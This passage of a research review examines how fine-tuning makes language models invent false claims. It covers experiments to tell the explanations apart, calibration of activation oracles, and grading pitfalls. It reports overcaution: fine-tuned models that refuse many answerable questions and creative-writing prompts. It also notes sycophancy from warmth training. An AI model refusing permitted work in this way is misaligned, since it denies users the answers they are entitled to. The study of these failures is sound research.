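The two results differ less than they seem to. If about 9% of GPT-4o's claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that roughly 18% of claims that follow an error are false, compared with 8% of those that follow a true claim. The risk more than doubles after an error, but most errors are still followed by a true claim. Neither figure proves that the first error caused the second, since a model may make several errors in a row when it reaches a part of someone's life it has little information about.

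### The clearest count: training on better answers

The explanations so far apply to any language model. Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), show how further training can change the balance. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which wrote biographies after seeing a few examples in its prompt. When it could also consult retrieved documents, its biographies became much more accurate. Lin and colleagues then used biographies of 500 people, written with or without documents, as training data. They tested the resulting models, without documents, on 183 people:

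| Model | Source of training answers | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base model with documents | – | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT | Model's own | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT | Written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO | Model's own, more factual ones preferred | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO | Written with documents, preferred to model's own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

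Preference training that favored answers written with documents cut the average number of true claims from 14.4 to 12.7 (12%) and raised the average number of false claims from 22.0 to 34.9 (59%). These averages don't show whether the true claims made after training were all ones the model had made before or included new ones.

Lin and colleagues give the same explanation as the guessing view, which is that the documents supplied facts the model had never learned. Supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from those documents did only slight harm. DPO probably did more harm because every preferred answer drew on documents and every rejected one came from the model's own memory, so training pushed the model away from the kind of answer it could support. In the more successful DPO run, the preferred and rejected answers both came from memory and differed in how factual they were.

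The extra false claims here are unlikely to come from the model copying the length of its training answers, which *InstructReplay* (2026) found that models do after factual fine-tuning. The biographies written with documents, which DPO trained the model to prefer, contained about 35 claims each, slightly fewer than the base model's 36. After training, the model wrote about 48 claims per biography.

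*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) controlled for length by keeping the same number of claims in every version of a training answer. When Mistral 7B Instruct was fine-tuned on claims from Wikipedia, 54.9% of the claims in its biographies were supported. Fine-tuning it instead on its own biographies, with the claims that Wikipedia didn't support removed, gave 69.5%. Using a probe on the model's activations to select which of its own claims to keep gave the best result, 76.6%. That training data was less factual than the Wikipedia data, but it matched what the model appeared to represent as true. The three tuned models wrote answers of similar length and declined to answer about equally often.

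#### Rewards for detail

Lin and colleagues also trained the much larger Llama 2 70B to follow general instructions. After SFT on human-written answers, its biographies averaged 21.1 true and 26.8 false claims. DPO with a reward for following instructions well raised the averages to 24.6 true and 35.0 false claims, and made the biographies 22% longer. On average, the biographies gained more than two false claims for each additional true one. This supports the view that preference training can encourage models to invent claims by rewarding detail whether or not it is true.

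FLAME, a method for reducing false claims, first identifies the instructions that call for facts. For those instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses answers from the base model instead of answers written by people, and direct preference optimization (DPO) adds pairs in which one answer is more factual than the other. The FLAME model averaged 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims per answer. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary DPO model 51.2% of the time, so the drop in false claims didn't make it noticeably less helpful.

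### Changing the loss only on factual words

A mixed answer also contains many words that state no fact, and a training method could leave those alone. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) marks the words in each training answer that carry facts, such as names and numbers. It gives each sentence a risk from 0 to 1, which is higher when the sentence's facts have less support. Because errors can build on one another, a sentence inherits the risk of any earlier sentence it relies on if that risk is higher.

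The ordinary SFT loss still applies, with an additional penalty on risky factual words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t} \tilde r_t\,\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

Here *r̃<sub>t</sub>* is the sentence's risk, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to the training answer's word, *N* is the number of factual words and λ is 0.1 in the best setting. The second factor is 0.1 when *p* is 10% and 2.3 when *p* is 90%, so the penalty falls mostly on confident predictions.

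The penalty applies only if the word is the model's first choice and would still be after its probability is multiplied by 1 − *r̃*. Suppose the model gives a date a probability of 90% and the next most likely option 5%. With a risk of 0.5, the date would fall to 45% and the other option would rise to about 28%, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, the date would fall to 18% and the other option would rise to 41%, so the penalty doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues added this condition to avoid pushing the model towards a different word, but it also exempts the claims with the least support.

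PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 73.0% to 75.7% for Qwen3-8B, from 71.5% to 72.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 74.0% to 74.5% for Qwen3-4B. All three tests give the model documents to work from, so they don't show whether PRISM reduces invented claims in long answers written from memory, where inherited risk should matter most.

### Retraining and resampling activation oracles

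Activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's internal activity, have a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues argue that many questions in the original training data can't be answered from the activations the oracle receives. Training the oracle to answer them anyway rewards guessing and vagueness.

They replaced these questions with ones about what the target model was about to write. Another model split the target's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in the target's activations on that part. Together with other changes, this made the oracle's answers much less vague but only slightly less likely to contain invented claims.

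Resampling helped more. Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle for a target's secret word ten times, with some randomness, and accepted an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% overall to 94.3% on accepted answers, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Out of 100 cases, the filter kept about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and discarded about 28 right answers.

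Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether such agreement works as a measure of confidence. They ran the secret-word task 6,000 times on each of four oracles and compared several methods. For agreement, they took 20 samples and used the share that gave the most common answer. They also asked each oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100:

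| Oracle | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.057 | 0.582 | 0.829 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.851 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.177 | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.134 | 0.562 | 0.887 | 0.531 |

The models' stated confidence was useless. Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among sampled answers separated right from wrong fairly well on all four oracles. Treating the agreement rate as a probability takes more care, because it depends on how random the sampling is. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good level of randomness.

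The oracles also held more information than their written answers showed. When Torrielli and colleagues scored 20 candidate words directly, accuracy rose from 21–43% to 53–65%, and AUROC rose to at least 0.92. In free text, the oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead. Scoring candidates requires a list of possible answers, which someone investigating an unknown secret won't have.

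Agreement between long answers has to be measured claim by claim, because a model will rarely write a whole biography the same way twice. *IUQ* (2026) samples several complete answers and counts how many support each claim, then adjusts the claim's score if earlier claims in the answer look unreliable. A true but minor detail can still score badly if the other answers don't mention it.

### Which claims each view expects to be false

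The five explanations all allow for mixed answers, but they differ on where the false claims should appear and whether the model should repeat them:

| View | Claims most likely to be false | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to guess | Facts the model never learned, of the kinds its training answers include | Vary, unless one guess dominates |
| Interference from new facts | Facts it once knew less securely, about things that resemble the new ones | May settle on one wrong answer |
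| Undone preference training | Unfamiliar details that the chat model would have declined to give | Vary |
| A different speaker | Anything the new speaker would get wrong, including facts the model still stores | Often repeat, if the speaker holds a definite false belief |
| Overconfidence from preference training | Details that make an answer look complete and that judges rarely check | Can vary even if each answer sounds certain |

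The FLAME biographies fit the first view best, because the model made more false claims when its training answers contained facts it lacked. The increase in false claims after ordinary DPO in the larger model fits the last view. Neither count separates facts the model had lost from facts it never had, so interference could explain some of the false claims.

### Errors that agreement misses

Comparing samples detects errors best when a model guesses differently each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples of an answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the samples varies, detected other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On the repeated errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, about as well as random guessing or worse. These low scores follow almost by definition, since the researchers selected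 errors on which the samples agreed. More surprisingly, they found that larger models make far fewer of the varying errors than smaller models, but about as many of the repeated ones.

Fine-tuning could produce repeated errors in several ways. A model that has taken on the persona of a nineteenth-century speaker may say every time that there are 38 US states. A model can also guess consistently if one answer dominates the unfamiliar training examples, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest. The activation oracle that answered "The number 10" to four different arithmetic problems might also pass a test of whether repeated answers agree.

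Errors that follow other errors are also harder to detect. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims straight after another false claim than for the first in a run, although the later ones were almost four times as common. Once a false claim is in the text, the model's uncertainty about what should follow can be quite low. Comparing complete answers generated from scratch should help, because many won't contain the first error.

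A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made the same error in every sample. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues ran one model's answer through another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the first model improved the detection of repeated errors in all four models they tested. Two models fine-tuned on the same data might share more errors, which would make this check less useful.

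## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Suppose a chat model makes things up more often after being fine-tuned on short, confident, correct answers, half of which it didn't already know. Most of the five explanations can account for that result. The table lists what each explanation predicts for four measurements taken before and after the training. Unknowable questions are about things that don't exist or that the model can't have learned about. "Shared" marks a prediction made by two or more explanations, so that result can't tell them apart.

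| View | Held-out known facts | Abstention on unknowable questions | False claims per long answer | Calibration of word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to guess | Little change (shared) | Falls (shared) | More (shared) | Little change |
| Interference from new facts | Fall, mostly for facts like the new ones | Little change (shared) | More, on subjects like the new ones | Worsens if confidence outlasts the facts |
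| Undone preference training | Little change (shared) | Falls (shared) | More (shared) | May improve (shared) |
| A different speaker | Fall on all subjects if the speaker is careless | Falls if the speaker never hedges (shared) | More if the speaker is careless (shared) | No clear prediction |
| Overconfidence from preference training | Little change (shared) | Little change (shared) | Little change, but high from the start | Poor from the start, may improve (shared) |

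These are the simplest forms of each view. A guessing habit could also make the model give wrong answers about facts it knows, for example if it learns to answer from the type of question and ignore the name in it.

The guessing view and the view that fine-tuning undoes preference training differ only in their predictions about calibration. Calibration is weak evidence for choosing between them, because supervised fine-tuning can worsen it by itself. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to vary the starting model or the training examples.

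### A base model and its chat version

This experiment fine-tunes a base model and its chat version on the same examples for the same number of steps, and keeps an unmodified copy of each as a control. The main measure is how often each of the four models invents an answer to an unknowable question.

If fine-tuning teaches guessing or changes which speaker the model imitates, both the base model and the chat version should make up more answers afterwards. If it undoes preference training, only the chat version should. Interference should make both models get questions wrong that they could answer before, with little effect on how they handle unknowable questions. If preference training produced the overconfidence, the chat version's word probabilities should be less well calibrated than the base model's before fine-tuning starts.

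The two versions may have learned different facts, so the training set should contain only facts that both have learned or that neither has. A base model also needs a way to decline to answer, so researchers can put a few example questions and answers in the prompt, with "I don't know" as some of the answers, and use the same prompt for all four models.

#### A worked example with invented results

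The percentages below are made up. They show how often each model invents an answer to 1,000 unknowable questions, in three imaginary outcomes of the experiment:

| Invented outcome | Base, untuned | Base, tuned | Chat, untuned | Chat, tuned | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learned guessing | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 points |
| B: undone preference training | 50% | 52% | 20% | 50% | 28 points |
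| C: some of both | 50% | 65% | 20% | 55% | 20 points |

The interaction is how much more fine-tuning changes the chat model than the base model:

$$I = (\text{chat}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{chat}_{\text{untuned}}) - (\text{base}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{base}_{\text{untuned}})$$

In outcome A, this is (50 − 20) − (80 − 50) = 0. In outcome B, it is (50 − 20) − (52 − 50) = 28. The chat model's results are the same in both, so studying the chat model alone couldn't distinguish them. Outcome A would also fit the speaker view, which needs a different test.

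An interaction in percentage points can appear even when fine-tuning has the same effect on the odds in both models. In outcome A, fine-tuning quadruples the odds of an invented answer, from 1 to 4 in the base model and from 0.25 to 1 in the chat model. If the base model had started out inventing answers 90% of the time, quadrupling the odds would have raised that only to 97%, and the interaction would be about 23 points. Researchers should report the odds too. The "I don't know" examples in the prompt also help, by keeping the base model's starting rate well below 100%.

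With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions gives the interaction a standard error of about 3 points. Differences between training runs add to this. If the invention rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, training each model only once adds an error of about 7 points, which is enough to make outcome C hard to identify. Training each model five times would reduce this added error to about 3 points.

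Even a clear interaction would not prove that further fine-tuning had undone preference training in particular, because the chat version has also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 can be used to test the two stages separately, since their developers released the model after each one. If further fine-tuning reduces abstention as much in the SFT-only version as in the version with preference training, the loss isn't specific to preference training.

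#### What researchers have done so far

The closest existing study is *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025), which fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on either known or unknown facts. Training on unknown facts led to lower factual accuracy than training on known facts, and the gap widened as training went on. The gap was consistently smaller in the instruction-tuned models, so the harm from unknown facts doesn't depend on fine-tuning undoing earlier preference training. The study scored accuracy on short questions and the share of supported claims in longer answers, but neither measures whether a model has stopped declining to answer, so the abstention half of the experiment still needs to be done.

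### Known facts, unknown facts and no facts

One experiment fine-tunes three copies of the same model on different sets of questions and answers. The first set covers facts the model can already recall, the second covers facts it can't, and the third contains questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as "Ana lives in Oslo. Where does Ana live?" The third set trains the model to answer briefly and confidently without having to recall anything. A fourth copy, with no fine-tuning, is the control. The experiment measures how accurately each copy answers questions about facts the original model could recall but that were left out of training, and how often it abstains when asked about invented names.

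The guessing view predicts that only the unknown facts will reduce abstention, and the interference view predicts that only the unknown facts will damage old knowledge. All three sets should reduce abstention if fine-tuning undoes preference training, or if it changes the speaker and the three sets sound alike. If the fault lies in the earlier preference training, the choice of set should make little difference.

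Measuring abstention after training on known facts alone would therefore be especially informative. Kaplan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both included an all-known training set but measured accuracy rather than abstention. Becker and colleagues counted refusals, but all their training sets included examples of declining, which could have preserved the models' tendency to decline.

A related measure is how well a model can tell which questions it will get right. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* tested this by asking seven models whether they could answer a question correctly and comparing their predictions with the results. Ordinary training on facts raised accuracy in all seven but made six of them worse at this judgement. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely better than chance. The paper didn't compare training on known and unknown facts, so it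 isn't clear whether the new facts or the new habit of answering caused the decline.

### Unknown facts with natural names

Kaplan and colleagues compared name-like places with random identifiers, but this comparison can't rule out a guessing habit as an explanation, because a model may treat identifiers as a separate kind of question.

A better test would use natural names throughout and vary which old facts the new facts resemble. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the occupations of invented people with Polish names and another copy on the occupations of invented people with Korean names, then ask both copies about the occupations of famous Poles and famous Koreans. Each group of famous people would serve as a control for the other, and the wording of the question would stay the same.

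If new facts disturb similar old ones, the copy trained on Polish names should forget more about Poles, and the other copy more about Koreans. If the model has instead learned a general habit of guessing occupations, or learned to imitate a careless speaker, each copy should forget equally about both groups. If either of the two explanations centred on preference training is right, both copies should forget little about either group.

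A guessing habit might depend on how the name sounds. To check this, researchers could ask about invented people from each country who were not in the training data, and count how often the model declines to answer. If the copy trained on Polish names guesses more readily about unfamiliar Poles but not unfamiliar Koreans, a guessing habit could still explain the results. The wrong answers would also help separate the explanations, because interference should lead the model to give a famous Pole the occupations of the invented people in the training data with the most similar names, whereas a guessing habit should produce whatever occupation was most common in training.

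The two training sets would also need to be equally surprising to the model. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and measured how far a key word from each text spread into unrelated answers. After training on a text that said people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model completed a sentence about polluted water with the claim that it is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". The less probable the key word had been in its context before training, the more it spread, and it spread very little when its probability had been above about one in a thousand. If the Korean names happened to be paired with less expected occupations, that alone could look like interference.

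Material suited to such tests already exists. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a set of fictional events for the years 2030 to 2035, with 24,530 people, places and other items such as "Typhoon Kael". The facts are new but contradict little that a model has learned, whereas an older test that moves the United Kingdom to Oceania clashes with what the model has read about European football. The researchers designed the fictional events mainly to measure how well models learn new facts, so the comparison between similar and dissimilar old facts remains to be done.

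### The same facts in a different voice

An experiment to isolate the effect of the speaker should use training answers that contain only facts the model already knows. Another model can rewrite each answer in a careful, a careless and a neutral voice, keeping the claims the same. The neutral rewrite is the control, because rewriting changes a text even when no change of tone is intended. Researchers can then fine-tune a copy of the model on each version, count its false claims in biographies of a fixed length, and measure how often it abstains on unknowable questions. Only the speaker view predicts that the careless version will cause more fabrication than the careful one.

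The same design can vary detail by using training answers with either five or fifteen known claims. This test separates the explanations less clearly, because a model that has learned to write fifteen claims will run out of facts about an obscure person whichever explanation is right. A strong effect would still support the idea that rewarding detail encourages invention.

The warmth experiments come closest to telling the explanations apart. The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), adds two checks. Warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of restraint is an unlikely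 cause. However, the refusal results don't show whether the models still admitted ignorance. The training answers also weren't limited to facts the models knew.

### A few honest "I don't know" answers

Another experiment leaves all the unknown facts in the training data and adds a small share of examples, perhaps 2%, in which the model declines a question it can't answer. As a control, researchers attach the same number of refusals to randomly chosen questions. They then measure how often the model abstains, its accuracy on held-out known facts and its calibration.

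If fine-tuning teaches the model to guess, adding well-placed refusals to the training data should restore much of the lost abstention. Any interference between new and stored facts should continue, because the model still learns every new fact. If fine-tuning leads the model to imitate a different speaker, a few honest examples could make it more careful on every subject, even about facts it still stores. If preference training caused the overconfidence, the model might decline to answer more often while its word probabilities stayed too extreme.

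If fine-tuning only hides an earlier habit, a chat model that no longer shows the habit should recover it from fewer examples than a base model needs to learn it for the first time. Shi and colleagues saw quick recovery but did not compare it with how quickly a base model learns the habit.

Parts of this experiment have also been done. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared an untuned model with ordinary fine-tuning and two forms of abstention training. One used correct answers to choose which questions the model should decline, and the other used signs of the model's own doubt. Both reduced hallucination, with no detectable difference between them. Giving the doubtful questions extra weight without changing their answers to refusals had no effect, so more practice on difficult questions doesn't explain the reduction. There were about seven useful refusals for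 every refusal of a question the model would have answered correctly.

Failure to generalise would be harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models to decline 1,000 questions that they had answered wrongly without drawing on knowledge of the subject. The models then declined only 28% of questions where true associations with the subject had misled them. Training on this second kind of error raised refusals on new examples of it to only 33%. A few honest examples could therefore fail to correct a model's mistakes about familiar people because those mistakes are hard to detect from the model's internal states, whatever caused them.

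### Preference training again afterwards

The remaining experiment starts with copies of a chat model that has stopped abstaining after narrow fine-tuning. One copy gets another round of preference training, on ordinary pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness or style. A second gets preference training on the same number of pairs, but in some of them "I don't know" is preferred to an invented answer, and in others a correct answer is preferred to a needless refusal. A third gets supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the second set, to check whether training on comparisons has any added effect.

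If fine-tuning undid the earlier preference training, even the ordinary pairs should restore some abstention. If the guessing view is right, only the pairs about knowledge should do so. On the speaker view, the ordinary pairs might also restore abstention by bringing back the assistant's usual voice, and the model should then also become more accurate about facts it still stores. Neither set of pairs should recover facts that interference has erased. If preference training itself contributes to overconfidence, the ordinary pairs should make the model's word probabilities less well calibrated.

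*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* tested a version of this with supervised training in place of preference training. After the models had learned new facts, researchers trained them to judge whether they could answer. All seven became better at this than they were originally, and none lost more than one percentage point of the accuracy they had gained from the new facts. So a model can relearn the limits of its knowledge without losing the new facts. The result doesn't show whether ordinary preference data would have the same effect, or whether a model that correctly judges that it can't answer will decline to do so.

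In Becker and colleagues' test, OLMo 3 declined to write 200 of 500 biographies after DPO, and most of the rise in its refusals came at that stage. This hints that preference training itself can increase refusals, but the model hadn't been damaged by narrow fine-tuning before DPO, and the comparison doesn't separate preference pairs about knowledge from other pairs. Becker and colleagues also leave open whether their method, which removes unknown claims from the training answers, would add to the benefits of later preference training.

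Zheng, Shao and colleagues did use preference pairs about knowledge. They used DPO to train the model to abstain rather than invent an answer about unknown names, and to answer rather than refuse when asked about facts it had just learned. They aimed to add new facts, not repair a damaged model, so a comparison with ordinary pairs is still missing.

### Measurement pitfalls

#### Missing controls and unequal training

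Without an untuned control, researchers can't tell whether a training method reverses harm from fine-tuning or improves on the original model. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, ordinary fine-tuning left hallucination the same as in the untuned model or slightly worse. Comparing abstention training only with ordinary fine-tuning would have made abstention training seem to reverse harm that fine-tuning had barely caused.

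General tests can't replace tests on held-out facts, because a model's general score can rise while its accuracy on those facts falls. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* reports that after Qwen2.5-7B was trained on trivia, its accuracy on other trivia questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 68.7% to 71.3%.

Two datasets of the same size can change a model by different amounts, because unexpected answers cause larger changes to the weights. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) measured how far a fine-tuned model's predictions moved from those of the original. The distance at first shrank as the training set grew, then rose sharply beyond a certain size, especially when the training set contained facts the model had poorly mastered. Comparing models at a single dataset size could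 therefore be misleading. It would be safer to test each model at several points in training and report how far its predictions have moved from the original's.

Researchers can also test directly whether forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Kaplan and colleagues penalized moving the weights away from an earlier copy of the model. Forgetting stayed near 10 points unless the penalty was so strong that the model had trouble learning the new facts. In that experiment, at least, what the model learned seems to have mattered more than how far its weights moved.

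Repeated runs are as important for the controls as for the method under test. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* reports variation between random seeds for its main method, but a small advantage over another method could still come from chance variation in the other method's results.

#### Graders that miss vague answers

A vague answer contains few claims that a grader can mark as false. If fine-tuning changes "born in Leeds in 1921" to "born in England in the early twentieth century", the number of false claims may fall even though the model has learned no new facts. Bauer and colleagues therefore score activation oracles separately for inventing details and for being specific enough to be wrong. They warn that judging vagueness reliably requires careful prompts and manual checks.

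Graders also have to decide what counts as abstention. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items added to Minecraft after the models' reference documents ended. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide none, then gave the figure for golden horse armour. This reply is confident and false, but a grader looking for refusals might count it as one.

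Thakur and colleagues count a reply as a correct abstention only if it admits not knowing. When they also accepted replies that denied the item existed, their findings about the effects of step-by-step thinking and of a model's release date changed. Their automated grader matched the majority verdict of human judges on 96% of 70 sampled replies, and most of the disagreements involved a reply that admitted ignorance and then denied the item existed.

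#### Abstention at the cost of useful answers

A model can abstain on every unknowable question by refusing everything, and the October 2026 results from DeclineCraft show how close a real model can come to this. The test has 300 questions that the models shouldn't be able to answer and 700 that they should. For the results given here, the models received five passages from the game's wiki with each question. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version fine-tuned to decline when it lacks support for an answer, abstained on 89.3% of them but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

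That amounts to about 268 justified refusals and 395 needless ones. Failed searches can't explain most of the needless refusals, because the search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues plotted abstention against willingness to answer for all the models. Trust-Align 3B and two other models fine-tuned to abstain lay on or near the best trade-off that ordinary models had already reached. Fine-tuning had made them more cautious, but they were no better than the best ordinary models at choosing which questions to refuse.

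A single score can hide a model's failure to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Rehearsal, one of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested, raised a model's F1 score on questions about nonexistent concepts from 35% to 67%. But the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 13.8 points to 1.4, so it ended up refusing both kinds almost equally often.

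FActScore can mislead in the same way if refusals count as fully supported, as they do in Becker and colleagues' version. Their method raised the score for Qwen's biographies from 34.1 to 76.4, but the share of supported claims in the biographies Qwen did write rose only about half as much. On an instruction-following test, the tuned model also refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing and needed few or no facts.

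Comparing models at the same rate of answering helps tell the explanations apart. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) suggests also instructing one model to be more cautious or more willing to answer, and checking how its score changes. If the score rises sharply when only the instruction has changed, it mostly measures caution, and a higher score after fine-tuning may reflect only a change in caution.
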